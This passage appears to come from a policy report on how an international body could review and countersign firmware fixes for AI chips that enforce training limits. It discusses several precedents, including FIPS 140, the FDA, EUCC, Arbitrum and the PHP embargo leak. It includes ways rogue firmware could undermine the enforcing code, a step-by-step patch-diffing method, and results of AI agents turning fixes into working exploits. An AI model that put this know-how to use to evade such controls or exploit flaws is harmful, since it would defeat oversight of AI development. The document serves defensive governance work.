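Separate signatures do not keep programs apart once they are running. Suppose the rule-enforcing code ran on an NVIDIA GPU without further protection from the GPU's fully privileged system processor. New firmware for that processor, described as a fix for a crash, could overwrite the training limit in memory with a larger number. The rule-enforcing code would still have a valid signature, because the chip checks it only at start-up.

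CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* documents a gap of this sort. The MCU is a processor that works alongside Caliptra's core. As it starts, a program in read-only memory can lock the hashes of the chipmaker's public keys against tampering. In revision 0.9 of the specification, the firmware that runs next can undo the lock and corrupt the hashes, so designers must rely on that firmware to leave the lock in place. An engineer fixing an unrelated bug in that firmware would be editing code that can undermine later signature checks.

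The MCU's operating system separates ordinary applications from its privileged core, the kernel, so a fix to one application should be less dangerous. But chip designers can add their own drivers, which run on the kernel's side of the boundary.

Before exempting an image, the oversight body should have good evidence on at least these points:

- The hardware prevents the image from writing to the rule-enforcing code's memory or reading its keys. This has to include direct memory access, by which one component reaches another's memory without going through the main processor. Network cards already read accelerator memory this way.
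- Something other than the image sets up these protections, and the image cannot undo them. The MCU does this well for the keys that unlock its debugging functions. Its start-up program locks the stored hashes, reads them back, and halts if they differ from the fuses.
- The image does not supply the clock or the measurements that the rules use. Petrie and Aarne suggest performance counters as one way to count a training run's operations. If exempt firmware reported those counts, a dishonest version could halve them without touching the rule-enforcing code.
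- The image cannot disturb that code through the power supply. In 2019, researchers used an attack called Plundervolt to break into a protected area of Intel processors by lowering the voltage from software. Firmware that controls voltage may therefore need a countersignature even if it shares no memory with the rules.

Reviewers would need more than the chipmaker's own documents. They could test the separation better by writing a hostile version of the image, having the chipmaker sign it for a few test chips, and trying to break a rule with it. Since one failed attack is weak evidence that others would fail, the oversight body might also want a mathematical proof for the small amount of hardware and code that enforces the separation. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on NVIDIA's small on-chip processors appears to have such a proof already, but that does not show that the rest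 of the firmware is isolated from that logic.

Today's accelerator firmware is probably not modular enough for many fixes to be exempt. Chipmakers ship it in several pieces, but putting code in a separate file does not limit what it can access. Outsiders also cannot tell from what chipmakers publish which of a GPU's small processors are isolated from the others. Unless chipmakers let reviewers examine those designs, nearly all GPU firmware fixes will have to go to the approvers under question 3.

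With a separate guarantee processor, far fewer fixes would need a countersignature. In the "Interlock" version of flexHEG, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer that it can read. The processor can also recompute random samples of the accelerator's work to check that the results are correct. Petrie and Aarne intend this design to work without trust in the accelerator's internal operation, which would let the chipmaker patch most of the accelerator's firmware without a countersignature.

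| What the fix changes | If the rules run in the GPU's own firmware | If a separate guarantee processor enforces them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver on the host | No chip signature | No chip signature |
| System processor firmware | Countersignature | Chipmaker's signature, unless the rules rely on its measurements |
| Server's management controller | Chipmaker's signature, if it cannot alter the GPU's voltage or signature checks | Chipmaker's signature, if it cannot alter the guarantee processor's either |
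| Rules, signing keys, signature checks or minimum version | Countersignature | Countersignature |

The right-hand column will not apply for some time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from the day a chipmaker starts work. Fitting the hardware to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the network card, might be quicker.

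### How the FDA treats patches to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, but its 2016 guidance on devices already in use treats most security patches as routine and lets manufacturers release them without telling the agency first. If a change only strengthens security and has no other effect on the device, the manufacturer generally just records its reasoning.

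The exceptions depend on what the change affects. RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance* quotes the FDA's examples of changes that may need a new submission: different authentication or encryption algorithms, new ways to connect, and a different update mechanism. An oversight body could adopt the last example almost word for word.

The severity of an accelerator flaw should determine how fast the approvers work, while the file's privileges should determine whether they have to sign at all. For medical devices, the timeline for a patch already depends on whether the flaw's risk is "controlled" or "uncontrolled", according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance*. US law requires manufacturers to fix ordinary flaws on a regular cycle and critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, so a more dangerous flaw calls for a faster patch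 rather than a heavier review.

The FDA's approach relies on the manufacturer to classify its own changes honestly. That is reasonable when the company has little to gain from disabling a safety feature and the agency can order a recall. An oversight body would be in a weaker position, because the chipmaker's own government might want a rule removed, and somebody could finish training the forbidden model before anyone noticed.

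### How FIPS 140 treats changes to cryptographic modules

Cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs a product's encryption, undergo more outside checking. US federal agencies that need encryption must use modules validated against a standard called FIPS 140. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, so two governments normally back each certificate.

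A certificate covers particular versions of a module, so a patched version has no certificate. The vendor's federal customers must then choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one that is not yet validated. Companies in the field spent two years working out a quicker route to validation for fixes to flaws with CVE numbers, and NIST adopted it in May 2018, according to Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018). atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020) adds that NIST waived its fee for these fixes to encourage vendors to patch.

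FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, keeps the route. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) lists twelve kinds of submission, four of which matter most here.

| Change to the module | What the testing laboratory must do |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing relevant to security | Confirm this independently, for example from differences in the source code, and test the affected requirements |
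| Fix for a security-relevant CVE | Confirm that the changes only correct the flaw, then run the affected tests and a set of standard ones |
| Under 30% of the security features | Justify the percentage, test the affected requirements against current guidance and run the regression tests |
| Anything larger | Test the module as if it were new |

The 30% limit applies separately to several categories, such as security services and self-tests, so changing two of ten services counts as a 20% change. This is a sensible way to estimate how much testing to repeat, but it would be a bad way to decide which AI chip fixes need a countersignature, because deleting one check out of fifty is only a 2% change and could remove the training limit.

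The CVE route would be a better model because it restricts the purpose of the change. The laboratory examines every modification and confirms that the vendor has added only what the fix requires. The vendor mostly does not have to meet guidance issued since the original validation, so a small repair does not grow into a large one. Once the repaired version passes, the flawed one normally loses its validation.

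None of the four FIPS 140 routes leaves the decision to the vendor. Even a change with no effect on security goes through an accredited laboratory, which the vendor hires. In effect, FIPS 140 has lighter and heavier reviews, but no equivalent to accepting a patch on the chipmaker's signature alone.

That thoroughness has meant long queues. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported early in the year that the previous 30 validations had taken 348 days on average, while NIST wanted to cut the process to days. An Intel module tracked in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* spent 250 of its roughly 341 days waiting for review to begin.

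The queue has since shrunk from 244 modules in late July (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 182 on 24 November (NIST, *Modules In Process List*, 2026). Only 12 of the 182 were waiting for review to start, and eight of those had reached that stage since late October. The other four had been there since 2025, possibly because their fees were unpaid, as NIST does not start a review until the laboratory has paid. About 50 modules were back with the laboratories to answer reviewers' comments. The module that had been under review longest had entered that stage on 30 July, almost four months earlier.

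NIST's list does not separate CVE fixes from new products, so it does not show how long urgent fixes alone wait. But the programme is a warning about staffing. In October 2025, Lawlor (2025) estimated that about 15 people were handling 236 modules. In an April 2026 notice, NIST acknowledged that its reviews had historically struggled to keep pace with the volume of modules and faster software releases. An oversight body that exempted no fixes from countersignature could easily fall behind in the same way.

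### Who settles disputed cases

Under FIPS 140, the laboratory proposes a category for a change and the validation authority can overrule it. If the authority decides that a change exceeds 30%, for example, the vendor must go through full validation. A laboratory that is unsure whether a change affects security can ask for guidance before submitting it. When someone finds a flaw in a validated module, NIST and its Canadian partner investigate with the laboratory, but the two agencies decide whether to revoke the validation, attach a warning or do nothing (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual*, 2024).

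An oversight body could divide the work similarly. The chipmaker would propose a category for each image in a new chip, independent engineers would test the isolation, and the approvers would vote on the exemptions. Those votes should require the strictest quorum, because each exemption gives up the right to review any later release of that image. Exemptions could also expire after a year or so unless the approvers renewed them, so that they would be reconsidered as attackers learned more about the chip.

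If exemptions expired unless every state agreed to renew them, a state that had lost confidence in one could end it by refusing. Any state could also refuse to renew an exemption to win an unrelated argument, which would slow down everyone's patches.

If a dispute over whether an image is exempt were still open when attackers struck, the safer default would be to require the countersignature and rely on interim measures, because a wrongly delayed fix would leave accelerators exposed for days, while a wrongly exempted image could remove the rules permanently. But an approver could then benefit from starting a dispute during a rival's emergency. The body could prevent this by accepting challenges only to future releases, so an image that was exempt when the attack began would stay exempt until the fix was released.

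## Telling reviewers about a flaw before the fix is installed

Approvers must see a fix to review it, and anyone who sees it can usually work out which flaw it repairs. Every affected accelerator remains vulnerable during the review. An oversight body with approvers from seven governments would therefore give each government a possible way into the others' data centres, and some of those governments employ people to break into foreign computers.

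### How a fix gives away the flaw

Suppose a GPU's firmware copies each message from the host into a 256-byte buffer. The old code copies as many bytes as the message's header specifies. The patch adds a check that rejects the message if that number is above 256. A reviewer who compares the two versions sees the added check and learns from it which function is faulty, which header field to tamper with and what value to put there. Turning the memory error into control of the chip takes more work, but the reviewer no longer has to search for the flaw.

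Outsiders usually get firmware only as a binary, the compiled form that the chip runs, so the comparison takes them longer:

1. A disassembler turns both binaries into readable processor instructions and divides them into functions.
2. A comparison tool pairs each old function with its new version by its structure, such as how its branches connect and which other functions it calls.
3. The tool discards the pairs that match. After a small security fix, this might leave a dozen functions out of several thousand.
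4. The analyst looks through those for a new comparison followed by a jump to an error message, which is how an added check typically appears in machine code.
5. The analyst works backwards from the check to find out what input reaches it.

A chipmaker could hide the fix among unrelated changes, but the reviewers would then have to review all of those changes. It could also encrypt the firmware so that only the chip can read it. That would stop outsiders from comparing versions, but reviewers would still need a readable copy.

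AI has made this comparison much faster. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, gave an AI agent 100 fixes for Linux kernel flaws that security researchers had shown to be exploitable. The agent received each code change and a virtual machine running the kernel as it was just before the fix. It could read the source code, run programs and use a debugger, but it could not search the internet. With one attempt per flaw, it crashed the kernel in 56 cases. Successful attempts took 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average. Repeated attempts raised the total to 64 cases.

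A state's reviewers would have the source code and perhaps some test chips, so they would be in much the same position as the agent. Outsiders attacking GPU firmware would lack the source code and probably a virtual machine to run it in. Causing a crash also doesn't mean an attacker can break in.

Two years earlier, an agent needed much more help. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports on a study by Kang and colleagues in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a small set of published flaws when given a written description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions.

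Keeping a fix secret during review protects chips only until release, when anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Exposure is the number of unpatched chips multiplied by the time they stay unpatched. For 10,000 chips, a three-day review adds 30,000 chip-days, and installing the fix on 5% of them a day, as in the earlier example, adds another 105,000. Most of the exposure therefore comes after release, but by then operators know about the flaw. During the review, a hostile government could use it against operators who don't know to look for an attack.

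### The reporting rules that already apply

Some governments would hear about a flaw whatever the oversight body decided.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadlines | Who is told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's 2021 regulation on flaws in network products | A product's maker learns of a flaw in it | 2 days | The industry ministry |
| Article 14 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act | A maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, 14 days after a fix or workaround is available for a final report | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
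| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, 2017 charter | An agency submits a flaw that the maker does not know about | 1 business day to notify other agencies, 5 for them to respond, 7 to settle disagreements before a board decides | The maker, within 7 business days if possible, if the government decides to disclose |

China's rule, in force since 1 September 2021, covers hardware and software. The maker must report a flaw within two days, whether or not a fix exists, and must include the affected versions and the flaw's technical characteristics. The ministry's reporting platform passes this information to the national emergency response centre and to a centre under the police ministry. The regulation also bars people who find and publish flaws from giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

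If Huawei found a flaw in one of its Ascend accelerators, it would have to tell the Chinese government within two days. It might also need a legal exemption before it could tell the other approvers. A foreign chipmaker that sells through a Chinese subsidiary may have to meet the same deadline.

Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. The response team that receives a notification normally shares it with its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold, although it can delay this on security grounds. The maker must describe the flaw and the attack in general terms, but does not have to hand over source code or a working exploit. European authorities would therefore hear within a day about flaws that attackers are already using, which are the emergencies that matter most here.

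The American process binds government agencies instead of companies. The government uses it to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep the flaw secret for spying and police work, and a board reconsiders each secret flaw every year. The charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it, so a flaw that a chipmaker submitted for countersignature would fall outside the process. The process could apply if American reviewers noticed a second flaw that the chipmaker had missed. But the charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners, and a treaty's confidentiality clause might count as such an agreement.

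A treaty could require a chipmaker that reports a flaw to any government to tell all the approvers at the same time. That would remove one state's head start, but more governments would know about the flaw.

### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given trusted security companies early details of flaws so that their products can block attacks when a patch comes out. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that members received notices about SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025. The dates come from Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers.

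Microsoft released its patch on 8 July. It later said it had seen attempts to exploit the flaws as early as 7 July, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770*. Microsoft attributed the attempts to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. The patch only partly fixed the flaws, and Microsoft issued an emergency update on 20 July. By then hackers had reportedly breached US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* lists the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, among the targets.

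It is only suspected that a MAPP member leaked the flaws. Childs thought a leak was the most likely explanation, and the dates fit, since the first known attempts to exploit them came 13 days after the first notice and a day before the patch. Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers* includes remarks to The Register in which Childs also pointed out that the attackers could get past the patch.

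The attacks could also have happened without a leak. In May, a researcher had broken into SharePoint at a hacking contest run by Childs's organisation, which announced the general types of flaw involved. Someone else could have used that hint to find the same flaws. After 8 July, anyone could compare the old and new code and see what Microsoft had missed, which could explain the later attacks.

Microsoft investigated, but as of August 2025 it was still unclear how the attackers had learned of the flaws. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that Microsoft suspended a Chinese member of MAPP in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft also reportedly suspected another Chinese group of using MAPP information before the 2021 attacks on its Exchange email servers.

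In July 2025, Microsoft cut back early access to flaw notifications for members in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, which would include China, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Claims Journal reports that these members now get a more general written description at the same time as the patch, instead of code that demonstrates the flaw. Because the restriction depends on the law where a member is based, Microsoft did not have to prove that anyone had leaked.

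An oversight body could not do the same, because its approvers have to see a fix before its release, and China would be unlikely to join a body that told it less than the other members.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 11 August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif reported a flaw that let attackers take over servers running PHP. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer had seen the first signs in 2024. PHP's security team worked by consensus and could not agree on one of several imperfect fixes, so the work repeatedly stalled. The team is now moving towards majority decisions. An oversight body that required unanimity could stall in the same way.

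The team had to tell many outsiders about the fix, because most users get PHP through distributors such as Debian and Red Hat. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) quotes Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, who put the number of participating vendors at close to 100. They had agreed to an embargo, under which nobody would publish before a set time. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that firewall companies such as Cloudflare could prepare rules to protect sites that would be slow to update.

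The PHP vulnerabilities stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release of the patch. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that someone posted the CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News that day, along with the affected versions and a warning that attackers could take over servers. The poster later claimed not to have known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

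PHP moved the release forward a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. It could not release the fix immediately because the fix was still being packaged, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, which the Foundation believes helped others to develop exploits. At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the planned release, the software supplier Chainguard published repaired copies of PHP, so attackers could compare the repaired and unrepaired binaries while most PHP users were still waiting for the fix.

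Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying that several security vendors had confirmed attacks. Adermann replied that the vendors had reported only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws. Barnes sided with the Foundation, arguing that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ended at the first probe would never last.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws before the public leak and four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). It is not clear whether the person responsible had inside information, had found the flaw independently or was a researcher running a test. The Foundation knew of no working exploit in circulation when it released the patches. Mass activity began shortly afterwards, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*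 (2026).

Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that PHP users had largely escaped a wave of mass hacking. But Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of the fixes was incomplete and PHP had to release another in November.

Lorenc's account of 16 October is the most worrying part for an oversight body. He says one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the flaw itself that night, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. Lorenc had a reason to stress how easy this was, because it helped to justify publishing early. But if his account is right, the name of the product was enough of a clue for Chainguard to find the flaw.

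### Four ways to limit what reviewers can pass on

| Method | What it hides | What assurance it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few cleared reviewers in a sealed room | The code and the flaw, from everyone outside the room | A check by the state's other experts |
| Binary without a description | The source code and the chipmaker's explanation | Confidence that reviewers understand the change |
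| Release to all operators when review starts | Nothing, but reviewers get no head start | The chance to stop a bad release before it runs |
| Commitment now, source code later | The source code and explanation, until the chipmaker reveals them | Any review of the source before signing |

Two or three reviewers from each approver would read the source code in a sealed room, on the oversight body's computers, without phones or a network connection. They would have to stay until the release because they could leak the flaw from memory; in the 256-byte example, it fits into one sentence. People might accept staying for a day or two, but not for three weeks. The room would also need its own AI models, since reviewers would otherwise work far more slowly than attackers.

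The reviewers should compile the source code themselves and check that the result is identical to the file they are asked to sign. This requires a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into the same binary. Without one, they could approve harmless source code and sign a binary made from something else. Britain had this difficulty at a centre where cleared engineers inspected Huawei's telecoms software. In 2019, the centre's oversight board still reported problems matching the code the engineers had read to the software on British networks.

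Having fewer reviewers lowers the chance of a leak. If each reviewer independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 14% with 15 reviewers and 63% with 100. The 1% is made up, and the calculation doesn't cover a government that orders its reviewers to talk. Summoning reviewers could also hint at the flaw, for example if three experts on one chip's memory controller were suddenly called in on a Sunday. To avoid this, the body could hold sessions on fixed days and use most of them for routine fixes, but an emergency might not be able to wait for the next session.

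Reviewers given only the new binary could still look for the flaw by comparing it with the old one. An intelligence agency with good analysts and AI models might need only a few extra hours to find it. A small state's reviewers might never work out why a function had changed, and would have to refuse to sign or sign on trust. Withholding the explanation would therefore mostly hinder the reviewers least able to misuse it.

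If operators got the fix when the review started, approvers would not learn about the flaw before operators did. But the chips would not run the fix until it was countersigned. In the meantime, operators could only disable features or isolate machines, while attackers studied the fix. Early release makes sense only if chips can temporarily accept the chipmaker's signature alone, but then approvers can't stop a bad release before it is installed.

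A milder version is to send operators an encrypted copy of the patch during the review and publish the decryption key once enough approvers have signed. Operators could copy the file to every server and plan their restarts in advance without learning its contents. This saves preparation time after approval, but approvers would still learn about the flaw before operators could install the fix.

A cryptographic commitment lets the chipmaker fix its account of the flaw now and reveal it later:

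1. The chipmaker puts the source code, the build instructions and a description of the flaw into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. It gives the approvers a hash of that file, together with the binary to be signed.
3. Once operators have installed the fix, it reveals the file and the random number.
4. The approvers hash the file and confirm that it matches. They then compile the source code and check that it produces the binary they signed.

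Without the random number, an approver that already had the old source code could try likely one-line repairs, hash each result and see which one matched. The hash stops the chipmaker from later changing its account of the patch, and a public log could record when the hash was made. But the hash does not show that the account is true. A chipmaker could commit to source code that deletes the training limit, and the approvers would find out only after signing. The approvers also have the binary from the start, so they could still find the flaw by comparing it with the old one.

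### Why states may refuse to sign what they cannot read

The case for telling reviewers more is that a state that knows nothing about a flaw cannot judge whether the emergency is real. A chipmaker's government could invent an attack to rush through a hidden rule, or describe an ordinary bug as urgent to avoid a full review. A state that suspected this would probably refuse to sign, so the secrecy meant to protect its chips would leave them unpatched. The state also could not protect its data centres in the meantime, because its operators would not know what to switch off.

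The chipmaker could prove that a flaw exists without explaining it. An approver might bring its own accelerator, store a secret number in a protected part of the accelerator's memory and connect it to the chipmaker's computer. If the chipmaker could read the number, the flaw would be real, provided the chipmaker had no legitimate way to read that memory. The approver would want to be sure of this before the test. Afterwards, it would have to let the chipmaker erase any record of the attack before taking the accelerator home.

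Cryptographers have worked on a version that needs no shared room. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. A team including engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits has produced such proofs for exploits against programs on a simple microcontroller. Producing them for a modern GPU, with its many processors and secret design, would be far harder.

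Neither method shows that attackers are using the flaw. For that, approvers would want records from a victim's machines, but those might contain the attack itself and so reveal the flaw too. Approvers might also disagree about what the records show, as Lorenc and Adermann did when they looked at the same reports.

Proof that the flaw exists also doesn't show that the release does nothing besides fix it, because the release could repair a real flaw and delete a training limit in the same file. Someone acting for each approver has to read the code to rule that out. Of the four methods, only the sealed room allows this before release without also showing the source code to the approvers' governments. Those governments could get the demonstration instead, along with instructions for protecting their data centres that reveal as little as possible about the flaw.

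## Agreeing a fast track in advance

A fast track is an emergency review procedure that the approvers agree on in advance. It still requires a countersignature, but it has a short deadline and either lighter checks or a smaller quorum. Without a fast track, the approvers would have to negotiate a procedure while attackers were exploiting the flaw, or follow the slower ordinary one.

Compound, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, had to wait to repair a bug in 2021. Holders of its COMP token vote on changes to its code. At the end of September, an update they had approved took effect with a bug, reportedly a "greater than" sign that should have been "greater than or equal to". It let some users claim far more free COMP than Compound owed them. The bug was public within hours, but any repair needed about seven days: two for notice, three for voting and two more before the new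 code took effect.

Compound had an emergency switch that let a small group pause borrowing and some other functions, but not the COMP payouts. On 3 October, someone used a function open to everyone to move about 200,000 more tokens, then worth over $60 million, to where users could claim them. The repair took effect more than a week after the bug did. The delay was meant to protect users by giving them time to inspect a change and withdraw their money if they disliked it, but the rules made no exception for a repair that almost everyone wanted.

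### Arbitrum's exception

Arbitrum One and Arbitrum Nova are networks that handle transactions on top of Ethereum, the blockchain Compound runs on. Like Compound's, their token holders vote on upgrades, but they also elect a 12-member Security Council that can take emergency action, according to the Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council*.

Nine of the council's 12 members must sign an emergency action. Routine upgrades needed only seven signatures until a proposal to raise the number to nine, which ChainSecurity's *Security Council AIP* reviews. An emergency action takes effect at once, without the delay that gave others time to object to a routine upgrade, and the extra signatures partly made up for that lost time.

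The council has published timelines for at least three emergencies.

| Emergency | What changed | From first notice to execution | Signing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Software upgrade for two flaws | 7 days | About a day to reach the quorum |
| October 2025 | One setting | 2 hours 7 minutes | At most 42 minutes |
| May 2026 | One added check | 66 hours 26 minutes | At most 40 minutes |

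In October 2025, 11 of the Arbitrum Security Council's 12 members were available within 22 minutes of the first message (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2025). The May 2026 emergency took much longer because the transaction was not ready to sign for nearly 66 hours (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2026), so a faster quorum would have saved almost no time.

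The 2024 emergency most resembles an accelerator patch, because it changed software that many operators had to install. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) describes how members received the source code and an outside audit on the morning of 21 September, started signing that evening and had enough signatures by the evening of the 22nd. They then waited three days so that operators could update. They were also ready to pause the affected type of program if someone worked out the flaw in the meantime.

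An oversight body would almost certainly be slower than Arbitrum's council, whose members are individuals elected by the same voters, share an interest in keeping the networks running, and don't need a government's permission to sign. Two of the three changes were also tiny.

### Who may declare an emergency

A severity score is the easiest trigger to write into a treaty, but it would set off the fast track constantly. In September, NVIDIA fixed 63 driver flaws that it rated high, which normally means a score of at least 7 out of 10. A flaw can also score 9 without anyone having exploited it, because the score measures how much damage an attack could do.

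A listing in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is better evidence of an attack. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as the maker's patch. The last condition is awkward here because the remedy may be the release that is waiting for a countersignature. Relying on CISA would also let one approver's government decide when an emergency begins for everyone.

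The approvers could instead ask for direct proof of exploitation, but such proof tends to arrive late. NHN Cloud disclosed its breach a week after the first attempt and still did not name the flaw. A trigger limited to confirmed attacks would also have excluded Arbitrum's emergencies. In 2024 and 2026 Arbitrum's council acted before anyone had exploited the flaws, and in 2025 somebody had set off the bug only on a test network.

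The EUCC, the European Union's scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and chips, has a broader trigger (European Union, 2025). Its special route for patches covers "a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects" on the product's security. The scheme's annex on patching does not specify who confirms the vulnerability, so the product's maker probably makes the first judgement.

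The rules for American voting machines are more formal. The federal Election Assistance Commission certifies the machines, and its *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* allows an emergency waiver when there is too little time for full testing before a federal election. The manufacturer and the state's chief election official must apply together. Both sign statements, and so does a testing laboratory, which lists the tests it has run, their results and when it expects to finish the rest.

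This waiver would be a poor fit for security fixes. It covers only changes that officials need in order to use the machine in the election, and a machine with a security hole usually still works. The waiver could also come too late, because a manufacturer can apply until five calendar days before the election, and the EAC then has five business days to grant it. If a manufacturer applied on the last permitted day before a Tuesday election, a Thursday, the EAC could answer two days after the vote.

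Washington State's rule for voting systems fits better. The Washington Administrative Code's *Emergency approval* section allows emergency approval of a modification if leaving the system unmodified could materially affect the security of an upcoming election. The code's *Application information for emergency approval* also requires the applicant to explain why a change in procedures would not solve the problem.

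For accelerators, the chipmaker could declare an emergency by showing records from a victim's machine, demonstrating a working attack on a current chip, or showing that details of the flaw were already public. A duty officer from an approver other than the chipmaker's own government would then have two hours to confirm the evidence. As in Washington State, the chipmaker should have to explain why turning off a feature or isolating machines would not be enough. A false alarm would then take up a day of the reviewers' time, although a government could still try to abuse the emergency declaration.

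### What the release may contain

A fast-track release should not change the governance module, which is the part of the firmware that contains the rules and the code that enforces and updates them. The chip could check this itself by storing the hash of the governance module from the last fully countersigned release and accepting fast-track signatures only if the new release's module has the same hash. If the flaw were in the governance module, the approvers could still work to the short deadline, but the chip would require the ordinary quorum.

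Even if the module is unchanged, firmware elsewhere on the chip may be able to overwrite the rules in memory. Reviewers would still have to read every other change, so the release should contain as few changes as possible.

The EAC applies a similar test to what it calls minor software changes. These must affect one discrete component, leave the vote-counting logic untouched and need less than about 100 hours of laboratory work. The EAC can approve such changes quickly. EAC's *CBG-CV25-9* (2026) records a change that let Clear Ballot's voting machines use a sensor they already contained. The company submitted it on 20 August 2026 and the EAC approved it the next day, presumably after the laboratory had finished its review.

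A small stopgap is easier to approve than a full repair. In May 2026, Arbitrum's council dealt with a flaw that would have let anyone cut the link that delivers approved upgrades. The council added one check that rejects the specific message needed to do this, and left the full repair to a later upgrade. A chipmaker could use the fast track for a few lines of code that block a dangerous command, then send the full repair through ordinary review.

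The release should also start from the source code of the last countersigned version and use the same compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary. If the chipmaker's engineers have added features since then, they would have to rewrite the fix for the older code. That is tedious, but otherwise the reviewers would have to examine months of unrelated work overnight.

It is harder to agree when to raise the minimum version number, because operators cannot then return to an earlier version if the fix crashes their chips. If the attackers are outsiders, the approvers could wait to raise the minimum until they finish the full review, since the operator has no wish to reinstall the flawed version. If the flaw lets operators evade the training limit, the minimum has to go up with the fix, and the reviewers should test for crashes more thoroughly.

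The EUCC lets a maker have much of this checked before any flaw turns up. The maker can submit its patching procedure when it submits the product for certification. The laboratory confirms that the update mechanism works as described, and that the certified part is separate enough that changes to the rest of the product won't affect its security. The certification report records the result.

After that, the maker can apply patches under the agreed procedure and has five working days to take the next step, which depends on the patch. For a patch outside the certified part, it only has to notify the certification body. For a minor change of a kind agreed beforehand, it sends the patch to the laboratory for review. A patch for a critical flaw needs a re-evaluation, but the maker may deploy it in the meantime. Major changes that repair less serious flaws may not be deployed early in this way.

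The EUCC can let makers patch first because its certificates are only documents, and a certified product will run new code whether or not the laboratory has seen it. Patching first on a countersigned accelerator would mean letting the chip accept the chipmaker's signature alone for a time. But the approvers could still copy the EUCC's advance inspection by testing the update mechanism and the barriers between firmware images, so that they would not have to repeat those tests in an emergency.

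### What reviewers could check in a day

The hours in this timetable are invented, but they show how a 24-hour review might fit together.

| Hours after the request | Work |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | Duty officers confirm the emergency and call in reviewers |
| 2 to 5 | Reviewers compile the source code and compare the result with the binary |
| 2 to 12 | They read every changed line and the code that depends on it |
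| 5 to 20 | They test the fix, the rules and ordinary jobs on real chips |
| 20 to 24 | Each approver decides, and its key holders sign |

The reviewers compile the code early because everything else depends on it. If their binary differs from the chipmaker's, they should stop. They should also rebuild the current release about once a month to find out before an emergency whether their equipment still produces the right file.

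Suppose the fix changes 300 lines and a careful reader covers 100 lines an hour, including the surrounding code, so the review takes three hours. A short change can still have distant effects, and a hurried reviewer could easily miss one wrong comparison sign, as Compound's voters did. Trail of Bits (2025) had two people spend a total of eight engineer-days over a week reviewing Arbitrum's code for replacing members of its Security Council. They found a problem with how the code removed an upcoming member. A one-day review would probably miss some problems of that kind.

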